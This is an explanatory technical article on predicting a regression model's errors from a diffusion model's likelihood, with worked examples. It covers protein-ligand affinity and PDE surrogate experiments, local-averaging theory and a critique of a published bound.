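# Predicting another model's errors from a generative model's likelihood

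## The two models and the score that connects them

A machine-learning model that predicts a quantity from an input is usually accurate on inputs that resemble its training data and less accurate on others, but it returns a number in both cases. One remedy is to train a second, generative model on the same inputs. This model learns the distribution of the inputs, so we can use it to compute how likely a new input is. If the first model's errors occur mainly on unlikely inputs, a low likelihood is a sign that a prediction may be wrong, even before anyone has measured the true value.

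Bishop proposed the method in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which relates the novelty of an input to the reliability of a network's output and tries the method on oil flow in pipelines. Two 2025 papers apply it with diffusion models, generative models that learn to remove noise from data, to anticipate the errors of a separately trained regression model. These are *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, by Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, and *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, by Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler.

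### Predictor, density model and error

A drug molecule, or ligand, acts by binding to a pocket in a protein, and its binding affinity is the strength of that bond. GEMS, a graph neural network, predicts the affinity from the structure of the protein–ligand complex. Graber and colleagues trained it on 10,510 complexes from PDBbind, a database that pairs 19,443 experimental structures with measured affinities. They then trained a diffusion model on the same complexes without the affinities. The diffusion model's input is the positions and types of the ligand's atoms and of the surrounding amino acids. GEMS also receives features from protein and chemical language models.

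The *predictor* is the model whose errors we want to anticipate, here GEMS, and ŷ(x) is its output for an input x. The *error* is e(x) = |ŷ(x) − y(x)|, where y(x) is the measured affinity. To compare errors across datasets, Graber and colleagues divide this by the variance of the affinities in the dataset, which can't be done for a single new complex. The *density model* is the diffusion model, a separately trained generative model that assigns a density q(x) to any input.

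A density is not a probability. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out, a probability comes only from integrating the density over a region, and the density at a single point can lie well above 1. The literature nonetheless calls q(x) the *likelihood* of x, even when x looks nothing like the training data, and works with its logarithm. The *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL, is L(x) = −log q(x), with the natural logarithm. It is high where the density is low, so a high NLL marks an unusual input. It can also be negative. In an experiment on the wave equation, Raonić and colleagues show one sample with a log-likelihood of 19.78 and a prediction error of 0.097, and another with a log-likelihood of 16.12 and an error of 0.227. The NLLs are −19.78 and −16.12, and the higher one goes with the larger error. (Their density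 covers the input together with the prediction, the *joint likelihood*.)

The NLL also depends on units. Writing coordinates in nanometres instead of ångströms makes each coordinate ten times smaller and the density ten times larger per dimension, so L falls by log 10 ≈ 2.30 per dimension. This shift is equal for inputs of the same size and doesn't change their order, but complexes differ in size. A complex of n atoms with its centre of mass fixed has 3n − 3 free coordinates, so L falls by about 269 for 40 atoms and 408 for 60. A change of unit can therefore reverse which of two complexes counts as more unusual.

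The *training distribution* p is the distribution that produced the training inputs. New inputs are *in-distribution* if they come from p and *out-of-distribution* if they come from any other distribution. Graber and colleagues built out-of-distribution test sets by excluding seven whole protein families, including the HIV proteases, from both models' training data. Measuring how L and e are related requires a *calibration set* of labelled examples that neither model was trained on, because both models perform better on their own training data than on new data. Graber and colleagues randomly split off 1,167 complexes as a validation set. These are close to a calibration set, but the loss on them helped determine the diffusion model's settings.

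### Computing a likelihood

A *kernel density estimate* places a small Gaussian bump on every training input and averages the bumps:

q(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−m/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here x₁, …, x_N are the training inputs, m is their dimension, and h, the bandwidth, is the width of each bump. With training inputs at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and h = 1, the density at 0.5 is 0.235 and the NLL is 1.45. At 3, in the gap between inputs, the density is 0.037 and the NLL is 3.28. Graber and colleagues summarize each complex's path through the diffusion model in 15 dimensions. They fit one density estimate to the summaries of in-distribution complexes and another to the rest, then compare the two log-densities. Their printed formula for the in-distribution estimate lacks the factor h^(−m). This omission adds the same constant to every log-ratio, so it doesn't change the ranking, but a log-ratio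 of zero no longer means that the two densities are equal.

A *Gaussian mixture* replaces the many bumps with a few fitted ones. Its density at x is a weighted sum of Gaussians, q(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where component k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and the weights sum to 1. For the same three points, a mixture with weight 2/3 on a bump at 0.5 and 1/3 on a bump at 5, both of unit width, gives an NLL of 1.32 at 0.5 and 3.52 at 3. These values differ from the previous model's, even though the data are the same, because L depends on the density model as well as the input.

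A diffusion model has no such formula. Training uses a process that adds Gaussian noise to the data, with variance v growing from 0 to some large V. Let p_v be the density of the noisy inputs at variance v. The network learns the *score*, ∇ log p_v(x), the direction in which that density rises fastest. In practice the network often outputs an estimate x̂₀ of the clean input behind a noisy x, and the score is then (x̂₀ − x)/v.

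Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that a deterministic motion reproduces the density of the noisy data at every noise level. They named its equation the *probability-flow ODE* (an ordinary differential equation). With v as the clock it is

dx/dv = u(x, v), where u(x, v) = −½ ∇ log p_v(x).

Gaussian noise spreads a density according to the heat equation, ∂p_v/∂v = ½ ∇·∇p_v. Since ∇p_v = p_v ∇ log p_v, the right-hand side equals −∇·(p_v u). The heat equation therefore becomes ∂p_v/∂v = −∇·(p_v u), which describes a density moving with velocity u.

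Following one moving point x_v, the same equation gives d log p_v(x_v)/dv = −∇·u. The divergence ∇·u measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart, and spreading dilutes the density. Integrating from v = 0 to V and rearranging yields the likelihood:

log q(x) = log p_V(x_V) + ∫₀^V ∇·u(x_v, v) dv

The computation follows the ODE from the clean input to the noisy end, where the density is close to a known Gaussian. It then evaluates that Gaussian and adds the divergence of u integrated along the path. Raonić and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the integral because they use the divergence of the score, which points in the opposite direction to u, so the two formulas are equivalent.

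For a general time variable t, this type of diffusion multiplies the score by −½g(t)². Song and colleagues give g² = dv/dt, where v is the variance of the noise. In terms of the standard deviation τ = √v, this is g² = 2ττ′. Graber and colleagues print g = √2 τ′ instead, which agrees only where τ′ = τ. The form from Song and colleagues is the one to use when reimplementing Graber and colleagues' method.

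Atom types are categories, not numbers, so Graber and colleagues give each type a learned vector of length 1 and attach it to the atom's coordinates. The ODE then moves positions and types together. At each step, the network estimates the clean complex, and the velocity points away from that estimate. The algorithm adds the divergence to a running total, then moves the complex and recentres it.

### Estimating the divergence

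The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of J, the matrix of partial derivatives of u. For an input with d coordinates, computing this sum exactly takes about d passes through the network at every step. *Hutchinson's estimator* avoids this by drawing a random vector ε, the probe, whose entries are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and computing εᵀJε = Σᵢⱼ εᵢJᵢⱼεⱼ. The average of εᵢεⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so εᵀJε equals the divergence on average.

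If J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), its diagonal sums to 4. The probe (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2. Random signs produce these two values equally often, so the mean is 4. Each probe takes about as much compute as one evaluation of u. Raonić and colleagues use 32 probes; Graber and colleagues describe "a few" per time step. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, so two inputs with nearly equal NLLs may swap ranks on a second run.

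### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance v grows from 0 to V = 99. The noisy data have variance 1 + v, so the score is −x/(1 + v) and the ODE is dx/dv = x/(2(1 + v)). Its solution is x_v = x₀√(1 + v), so every point ends at ten times its starting value. The divergence is 1/(2(1 + v)) everywhere, and its integral from v = 0 to 99 is ½ log 100 = 2.303. The final Gaussian has variance 100.

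| Input x | Endpoint | Log-density at the endpoint | Integral of the divergence | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −3.347 | 2.303 | 1.044 |
| 2 | 20 | −5.222 | 2.303 | 2.919 |
| 4 | 40 | −11.222 | 2.303 | 8.919 |

The direct formula for the NLL of a standard Gaussian, ½ log 2π + x²/2, gives the same values.

The end density is unknown for real data, so Graber and colleagues use the density of pure noise instead. In the example, this changes the variance from 100 to 99 and the NLL at x = 2 from 2.919 to 2.934. The error is this small only because the noise is much larger than the data. If the noise had stopped at V = 3, the same approximation would have given an NLL of 3.44.

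A wrong score does more damage. If the network had learned the score of data with variance 4, the procedure would return an NLL of about 2.11 at x = 2, which is correct for a Gaussian of variance 4 but wrong for the data. The likelihoods that Song and colleagues call exact are exact for the ODE that the network defines. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), a diffusion model also induces a second density, which belongs to the random process that generates samples and which nobody can evaluate exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that, with an imperfect score, a small training loss does not by itself guarantee that the ODE's density is close to that of the data. Graber and colleagues derive such a guarantee, but they must assume a limit on how much the gradients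 of the two log-densities differ along the path, which is close to assuming part of what one would like to know.

### Unusual, wrong, and how wrong

When using L(x), it is easy to confuse three questions: whether an input is unusual, whether the predictor will err on it, and how large the error can be.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of unusual input: those from a different distribution and outliers, which may simply lie in a low-density region of the training distribution. A rare type of ligand in a familiar protein family can be an outlier without any shift in distribution. A high NLL indicates low density under q, so it identifies inputs from a different distribution only when they fall where q is low. Both kinds of unusualness also differ from the predictor's own uncertainty. Li and colleagues note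 that a classifier trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck.

An input's likelihood does not determine whether the predictor errs on it. Nalisnick and colleagues give the usual intuition for a link, which is that a predictor has seen too few examples in a low-density region to decide reliably there. This is a reason to expect errors on unlikely inputs, but the predictor can still handle some of them well and fail on some likely ones. Raonić and colleagues plot error against likelihood and divide the plot into four quadrants. They set the likelihood boundary at 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training examples, and the error boundary at the 95th percentile of the errors on that sample. Likelihood is a good guide in two quadrants, where high likelihood accompanies small error or low likelihood accompanies large error. A third quadrant holds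 unusual inputs that the predictor handled well, which the user only checks unnecessarily. The fourth is dangerous because it holds inputs with high likelihood and large error, so the user gets no warning.

Estimating the size of the errors requires labelled examples, because multiplying every error by ten would change neither the likelihoods nor the order of the errors. For example, one can use the calibration set to fit a *monotone error envelope*, a non-decreasing curve φ such that e(x) ≤ φ(L(x)).

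Two *rank correlations*, Spearman's and Kendall's, describe how well a score orders inputs. They compare two orderings and ignore the distances between values. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the values' ranks. Kendall's takes the number of input pairs that both quantities put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. For five complexes with NLLs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5, respectively, Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so Kendall's is 0.6.

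The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when each input is either positive or negative. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive above a random negative, with 0.5 as chance. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. If errors above 0.8 count as positive, the five complexes contain two positives and three negatives. The NLL orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. If errors above 0.5 count as positive, it orders all six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 1.

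What AUROC measures also depends on which cases count as positive. Graber and colleagues count complexes from the out-of-distribution sets as positive, so their AUROC measures how well a score detects unfamiliar complexes. In the work of Raonić and colleagues, the positives are samples with large errors, so AUROC measures how well a score predicts failure. A detector could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on the withheld protein families and still be useless for finding the complexes that GEMS gets wrong.

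## Why errors may grow where training data are sparse

For predictors that average the labels of nearby training inputs, a formula gives the rate at which error grows as the density of training data falls. The formula's assumptions show when this relationship can fail.

### Averaging nearby labels

Suppose each training label is y = g(x) + noise, where g is the function to be learned and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation s. A *local average* predicts g(x) by averaging the labels of all training inputs in a small window around x. *Nonparametric Regression* (Chen, 2025) explains that if g is smooth, nearby inputs have nearly the same value of g, so averaging their labels mostly cancels the noise.

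If the window is a cube of side h in d dimensions, its volume is h^d, and about n h^d p(x) of the n training inputs fall inside it. The average of k independent labels has variance s²/k, so

variance ≈ s² / (n h^d p(x)).

Suppose n = 10,000, d = 1, the window has width 0.02 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Where the density is 1, the window holds about 200 training inputs and the standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07. Where the density is 0.01, it holds about 2 and the standard error is about 0.7. The second figure is too low because the count varies from window to window. When 2 inputs are expected, about one window in seven is empty, with nothing to average.

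If the density model is accurate, then p(x) = e^(−L(x)), and the standard error becomes

s / √(n h^d p(x)) = (s / √(n h^d)) · e^(L(x)/2).

The standard error therefore grows exponentially with the NLL. The densities 1 and 0.01 correspond to NLLs of 0 and 4.61, and e^(4.61/2) is 10, the ratio in the example. Every rise of 1.39 in the NLL doubles the standard error. More data or a wider window reduces the standard error at every NLL without changing this rate.

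Besides noise, the error includes a bias, because the window contains inputs at which g differs from g(x). If g changes by at most K per unit of distance, this bias is at most K times the window's diameter, whatever the density. A plot of error against NLL would therefore be nearly flat in dense regions, where the bias dominates, and would rise exponentially only where data are sparse.

In Chen's more exact formula for one dimension, part of the bias is proportional to g′(x)p′(x)/p(x). If the density rises to the right of x, more of the labels come from the right, and the average tilts towards them. This term depends on p′/p, the slope of the log-density, so two inputs with the same NLL can have different biases. Fitting a straight line instead of a constant inside the window removes the term.

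### The distance to the nearest training inputs

A *k-nearest-neighbour* predictor averages the labels of the k closest training inputs. Its noise is the same everywhere, but those inputs are farther away in sparse regions.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) treats the number of training inputs in a small region as a Poisson variable. The expected number within distance r of x is n p(x) V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the probability of finding none is exp(−n p(x) V r^d). This probability starts to fall steeply when the exponent reaches about −1, which gives a typical distance of

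r ≈ (n p(x) V)^(−1/d).

In d dimensions, the distance from x to the nearest training input scales as p(x)^(−1/d), or e^(L(x)/d) where L(x) = −log p(x). With 10,000 training inputs on a line, the mean distance is 0.00005 at density 1 and 0.005 at density 0.01. A predictor that averages the 200 nearest neighbours reaches a distance of 0.01 to each side at density 1 and a distance of 1 at density 0.01, and g may change completely over the larger distance. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) defines a critical distance such that the bias stays within half the tolerated error if all k neighbours lie closer. When the inputs follow a Gaussian, most training data lie near the mean, and predictions in the tails can be poor.

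Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2025) proved error bounds for predictors that use fixed-size windows and for those that use nearest neighbours in *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators*. With fixed-size windows, the bound scales as the training density to the power −1/2, because low density increases the variance. With nearest neighbours, it scales as the density to the power −1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions, because low density increases the bias. These are upper limits, so the actual error at a sparse input may be much smaller.

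A better predictor would widen its window only where data are sparse. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, call n p(x) the "local effective sample size" around x. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, a window of width h gives an error of 1/√(n h p(x)) from noise plus h from bias. The two are equal when h = (n p(x))^(−1/3), and the error then grows as e^(L/3). No fixed window can achieve this at all densities, but the least-squares fit among functions with slope at most 1 does so without any tuning, even though it minimizes a single sum over the whole dataset. In d dimensions, the same balance gives e^(L/(d+2)).

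The table shows how much the density-dependent part of the error grows when the density falls a hundredfold, which raises the NLL by 4.61.

| Predictor | Effect of low density | Growth with NLL | Factor for d = 1 | Factor for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Fewer labels to average | e^(L/2) | 10 | 10 |
| k nearest neighbours | More distant labels | e^(L/d) | 100 | 1.6 |
| Window tuned to each input | Both | e^(L/(d+2)) | 4.6 | 1.5 |

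The distance effect weakens quickly as the dimension grows. For d = 100, a hundredfold drop in density moves the nearest training input only 5% further away. The fixed window keeps its factor of 10 in theory, but in ten dimensions a cube of side 0.02 has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁷ and would almost never contain a training input. A predictor in many dimensions has to use distant examples, which are nearly as far from a typical input as from an unusual one.

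Differences in NLL also tend to be larger in high dimensions, which partly offsets this. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the NLL has a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. An input two standard deviations above the mean has an NLL 14.1 higher than average, which increases the distance to nearby training points by a factor of only e^(14.1/100), or 1.15. The distance effect stays strong only if the NLL rises in proportion to the dimension, as it can for an input that is unusual in every coordinate.

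The relevant dimension, d, may be much smaller than the number of coordinates. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) defines d as the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which for images can be far below the number of pixels. The density in the formula is then the density along that surface, which a diffusion model over all the coordinates does not compute.

### Why neural networks can differ

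Part of the argument also applies to neural networks, although they do not average nearby labels. Suppose the labels are free of noise and the network fits all of them exactly. The network and g then agree at the training input nearest to x. If neither changes by more than K per unit of distance, they differ at x by at most 2K times the distance to that input. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* uses this reasoning to relate a network's loss to the size of its training set. The main weakness is the assumed limit K, since fitting the training labels does not limit how steep the network is between training inputs.

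Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also proved a lower bound that applies to every prediction method, including networks. For each method, there is some function with slope at most 1 for which the error exceeds one twelfth of the local rate at some point, with a probability that does not vanish as the data grow. So no network can avoid the effect for all functions. But the bound concerns the hardest function for each method, and a network may do better on the function it actually has to learn.

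Linear regression shows how differently a well-suited predictor can behave from a local average. Suppose half of 10,000 training inputs are at −1 and half are at 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and g is a straight line. The fitted line has a standard error of 0.014 at the two clusters but only 0.010 at 0, where there are no training inputs. Because the true relationship is linear, the line can use all 10,000 labels to predict at 0, whereas a local average would have no labels to use there. Networks are more flexible than lines, but they also share parameters across the whole input space, so they can sometimes predict well in a gap between training inputs.

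Errors may also grow less than the exponential formula suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks' outputs on eight image and text datasets with the constant prediction that minimizes average training loss. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the outputs came to this constant prediction. They support the explanation that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominate the output.

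For squared error, the best constant prediction is the mean training label. Once a network returns this mean, a further rise in the NLL does not change the prediction, and the error depends only on how far the true label is from the mean. Error plotted against NLL would then level off, and even an extremely unusual input would have a small error if its label were close to the mean. Outputs do not always approach the constant, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to mislead a network. Their evidence also compares whole datasets, so it does not show that the output approaches the constant as the NLL of a single input rises.

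Networks can still learn more slowly where training data are sparse. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. For inputs on a sphere in d-dimensional space, they found that learning a wave of frequency κ around x takes a time of order κ^d/p(x), where p(x) is the density of the training data at x. They proved a version of this for the circle, where d = 2, and supported the general formula with experiments. Halving the density doubles the time, so if training stops early, the network will have larger errors in sparse regions, although in this model longer training removes the difference.

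Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, apply local averaging to a trained classifier's embeddings, which are its internal representations of the inputs, rather than to the inputs themselves. The variance is again inversely proportional to density, now the density of the embeddings. Two inputs that are far apart as images may have embeddings that are close together. If a network does behave like a local average, it may do so in embedding space, and the density of the raw inputs may then be the wrong one to compute.

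### A derivation from the average loss

Raonić and colleagues approach the link from a different direction. They assume nothing about how the predictor works, only that its average loss is small. Let ℓ be the loss, for example |y − ŷ(x)| or its square, let p(x, y) be the joint density of training inputs and labels, and let ε be the average of ℓ over this distribution. For any exponent α between 0 and 1, they conclude that with high probability

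log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, ŷ(x)) + a small term.

If this were right, a high joint likelihood would guarantee a small loss. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let A be the set of cases where ℓ · p(x, y) > ε^α, and B the set where ℓ > ε^α. If p(x, y) ≤ 1, then ℓ · p(x, y) ≤ ℓ, so every case in A is also in B.
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean ε exceeds t with probability at most ε/t. Setting t = ε^α shows that B has probability at most ε^(1−α), and therefore so does A.
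3. Outside A, ℓ ≤ ε^α / p(x, y). Taking logarithms gives log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y).
4. If log p(x, y) changes at a limited rate as y changes, replacing y by the nearby prediction ŷ(x) adds only a small term.

The first step assumes that a density is at most 1, but densities can be larger. The log-likelihood of 19.78 from the wave-equation experiment corresponds to a density of about 390 million. The conclusion can then fail almost everywhere. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y equal g(x) plus noise that is uniform between −0.0002 and 0.0002. A perfect predictor, ŷ(x) = g(x), has an average absolute error of ε = 0.0001. The joint density is 1/0.0004 = 2,500 throughout the band around g. With α = 1/2, the third step gives a loss of at most 0.01/2,500, or 0.000004, with a probability of at least 99%, but the loss is that small in only 2% of cases. The fourth step doesn't change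 the result because the density is constant across the band.

Suppose instead that the density is at most 1 everywhere. With ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/2, both ε^α and ε^(1−α) equal 0.01. In the second step, Markov's inequality already shows that the loss is at most 0.01 in at least 99% of cases, without using the density. The third step then divides 0.01 by the density, which raises the bound to 0.1 at a density of 0.1 and to 10 at a density of 0.001. Because the density is never greater than 1, this division never strengthens the bound. In the fourth step, Raonić and colleagues still use the stronger bound from the second step, ℓ ≤ ε^α, to show that the extra term is small.

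Changing units cannot fix the argument. If the density has a maximum M, the first step works with M ε^α in place of ε^α in the definition of A, and the bound becomes ε^α · M/p(x, y). Since M/p(x, y) is at least 1, this is again no better than ε^α. The 99% probability also applies only to inputs from the training distribution. The remaining 1% could include all the low-density inputs, and the argument does not cover inputs from other distributions. A valid bound of similar form exists for inputs from a different distribution, but its proof is different.

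Raonić and colleagues call the result a "heuristic relation" that "may not hold exactly". They list three assumptions: a small average loss, a good estimate of the likelihood, and a well-behaved density. They also say that experiments must establish whether likelihood indicates error in practice. They do not list the limit of 1 on the density, and the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the step that relies on it. The support for their method therefore comes from its experimental results, and the theoretical case for a link between density and error depends on arguments like the local average.

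### Task difficulty and label noise

The variance depends on the noise as well as the density, and the bias depends on how fast g changes. Neither the noise nor the rate of change of g can be inferred from the density of the inputs. Raonić and colleagues give two toy problems, each with a single input variable, and density is enough to predict the errors in one but useless in the other.

The first problem varies the density of the training data. The inputs form two bell-shaped clusters, centred at 1 and −1, and the training set has one input from the negative cluster for every ten from the positive one. Raonić and colleagues trained a small network on four target functions, with 100 or 200 examples from the positive cluster and a little noise in the labels. They then tested it on 512 new inputs from each cluster. The errors were 3 to 10 times larger in the rare cluster.

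Corresponding points in the two clusters differ in density by a factor of 10, or 2.30 in the NLL. For this ratio, a fixed window would make errors in the rare cluster √10, or 3.2, times larger, and the distance effect in one dimension would make them 10 times larger. The observed range is consistent with both, but four functions are too few to tell which mechanism is at work. A further experiment, in which Raonić and colleagues added examples to the rare cluster, is better evidence that density was the cause. Errors in that cluster fell until they nearly matched those in the common cluster, which barely changed. The functions must therefore have been about equally hard to learn in both clusters, as they have to be for density alone to rank the errors.

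The second problem keeps the density constant and varies the difficulty. The target is sin(πx/2) for negative x and sin(25πx) for positive x, and the training set has 5,000 noise-free examples with inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1. After 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the network fitted the slow wave well, but its predictions for the fast wave were close to the mean, about 0. Always predicting 0 there gives an average absolute error of 2/π, or 0.64. The input density is 1/2 everywhere, so every input has an NLL of 0.69, and the NLL ranks the errors no better than chance.

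Scarce data cannot explain this failure. About 2,500 training inputs lie in the positive half, roughly 200 for each full wave. The mean distance to the nearest one is 0.0002 and the slope of the target is at most 25π, or 79, so copying the nearest label would typically give an error below 0.02. Raonić and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity. Basri and colleagues' analysis suggests that training time may also matter. On the circle, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so the fast wave, which has 50 times the frequency of the slow one, would take 2,500 times as long to learn. In their model, a 2,500-fold drop in density, which would raise the NLL by 7.8, would cause the same delay. The toy network is neither infinitely wide nor trained on a circle, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much the target's difficulty can outweigh density. Raonić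 and colleagues use this problem to argue for the joint likelihood, which includes the prediction.

Label noise causes errors that no amount of training data removes. For a two-class classifier, Kotelevskii and colleagues separate the risk of a wrong label into two terms. The first is the error probability of the best possible classifier, min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), where η(x) is the probability that the label is 1. This term does not depend on the density of the inputs. The second comes from estimating η with limited data, and it shrinks as density grows.

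The same separation matters in regression when the value treated as true is a noisy measurement. In the example with 10,000 training inputs, the standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.7 as the density fell from 1 to 0.01. But a new measured label has its own noise, with standard deviation 1, so the typical difference between the prediction and that label rises only from √(1 + 1/200), or 1.00, to √(1 + 1/2), or 1.22. Noise in the test labels turns a tenfold increase into a 22% increase, and a test of the NLL on such labels would show only a weak link even if the local-average formula held exactly.

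Uneven label noise can make errors larger where training data are common than where they are rare. Suppose the labels in the common cluster of the first toy problem were ten times as noisy as those in the rare one. Averaging ten times as many labels in a fixed window would reduce the noise only by a factor of √10, so the noise part of the error would be about 3.2 times as large in the common cluster as in the rare one. The NLL of every input would stay the same.

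## Choosing which density to compute

The density of the inputs does not reflect how hard the target is to learn or how noisy its labels are. The joint density of the input and the predictor's output captures some of that information, as does the density of the predictor's internal features, f(x). These two densities differ in what they require and how closely they depend on the predictor.

| Density | What it requires | If the predictor changes |
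|---|---|---|
| Input, q(x) | Training inputs without labels | The density model and the scores stay the same |
| Joint, q(x, ŷ(x)) | Training inputs with labels, and a prediction for each new input | The density model stays the same, but the scores change |
| Features, q(f(x)) | Access to the predictor's internal activations | The density model needs retraining |

Graber and colleagues use the input density and call the NLL a "task-agnostic typicality score". The same diffusion model could be used with GEMS, a later version of GEMS, or a predictor of another property of the complexes. But it would give a complex the same score for all three, even if only one of them predicted it badly.

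### Unusual in which coordinates?

Suppose a positive input x has density e^(−x). The density is 0.61 at x = 0.5 and 0.14 at x = 2, so the second input is more unusual. If we instead describe each input by u = 1 − e^(−2x), the inputs stay in the same order, but their densities change. The density of u is the density of x divided by du/dx = 2e^(−2x), which gives ½e^x. This is 0.82 for the first input and 3.69 for the second, so the first is now more unusual. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates the same kind of reversal. With u = 1 − e^(−x), the density is 1 for every input, so it can't be used to rank them.

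Järve and colleagues also show when density is the best score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The best ranking orders inputs by q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of the out-of-distribution inputs. If q is uniform, this ratio is proportional to 1/p(x), so the NLL gives the best ranking. But a distribution that is uniform in x is generally not uniform in u, so the theorem helps only if we know in which coordinates the out-of-distribution inputs will be uniform. It also applies only to detection, not to predicting another model's errors.

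### What the prediction adds

The joint NLL has two parts:

−log q(x, ŷ(x)) = L(x) − log q(ŷ(x) | x).

The second is large when the prediction is implausible for that input. Suppose that, under the density model, the label for x follows a Gaussian with mean g(x) and standard deviation s. The second part is then

log(s√(2π)) + (ŷ(x) − g(x))² / (2s²).

With s = 0.1, a prediction that is off by 0.3 adds 4.5 to the joint NLL. The density model can compute this term only because it has learned roughly where the label lies, so it contains a second predictor. In effect, the joint NLL adds how much the two predictors disagree to how unusual the input is. If both have learned the same mistake from the same data, they agree, and the mistake adds little to the joint NLL.

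The toy problem with a slow and a fast wave, where the input density was useless, shows both a benefit and a weakness of the joint density. Raonić and colleagues trained a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and labels, and it reproduced the slow wave as a thin curve but blurred the fast one into a filled rectangle. For a fully blurred sine wave, the joint density at height y is 1/(2π√(1 − y²)), so the network's prediction of about 0 has an NLL of 1.84. On the slow wave, if the model blurs the curve by a standard deviation of 0.05, a correct prediction has an NLL of about −1.4, so the joint NLL correctly ranks the fast half as having the larger errors.

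However, even a perfect predictor would have an average NLL of 1.14 on the fast wave, still far above −1.4, so the score would mark its correct predictions there as suspect. Part of the signal comes from the density model's difficulty with the fast wave, which is useful only if the predictor has the same difficulty.

The diffusion model's training does not involve the predictor, so we can use one diffusion model with several predictors. Raonić and colleagues tried this on the wave equation with four network architectures, and low likelihood was associated with large errors for each. But one architecture, C-FNO, had higher likelihoods and larger errors than two of the others. We can therefore use joint likelihood to rank the predictions of one predictor, but not to decide which predictor is better.

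### Five scientific experiments

In the wave experiment, the predictor receives a random two-dimensional field and returns the field at a later time. Two parameters control the starting field: K, the number of wave frequencies in each direction, and r, which sets how fast wave strength falls with frequency. The 1,000 training examples have K between 20 and 28 and r between 0.75 and 0.85. The test examples have K between 16 and 32 and r between 0.675 and 0.925, so only about a fifth fall within both training ranges.

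Two experiments use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both, Raonić and colleagues tested on six families of starting conditions. For NS-PwC, they trained both models on one family, in which the fluid's rotation is constant within each square of a grid. For NS-MIX, they trained both models on three: sine waves, Gaussian vortices and shear layers.

The humidity experiment uses satellite data from NASA's MERRA-2 dataset. The predictor trained on South American data from 2016–2021, and the test covers 12-hour forecasts for 2023 over South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. In the last experiment, the predictor learned to outline brain tumours from 190 MRI scans of aggressive ones. The test scans include less aggressive tumours, a different type of MRI, and slices from the side.

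In the wave experiment, Raonić and colleagues flagged an input as out-of-distribution if its joint log-likelihood was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for 32 training examples. If the log-likelihoods were normally distributed, this would flag 6.7% of inputs from the training distribution. With 32 examples, the threshold has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the true share could easily be between 4% and 11%. For the brain scans, they used 0.25 standard deviations after comparing three values on the test scans, using labels that a user would not have.

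A classification is correct if it flags a large error or passes a small one, where "large" means above the 95th percentile of errors in the small training sample (the 90th for the brain scans). In the wave experiment, 85.5% of test samples were classified correctly, 10.5% were false alarms, and 4.0% were large errors that passed as in-distribution. The paper calls the 4.0% the false positive rate, although it is a share of all samples. It also reports a "false discovery rate", which appears to be the share of large errors that passed as in-distribution, because the ratio of the two rates is nearly the same for every diffusion-based score on a given dataset. This second rate is 12.6% for the wave equation, which implies that roughly 30% of the test samples had large errors. About four fifths of the test samples lay outside the training ranges, so the predictor's errors must have been small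 on many of those.

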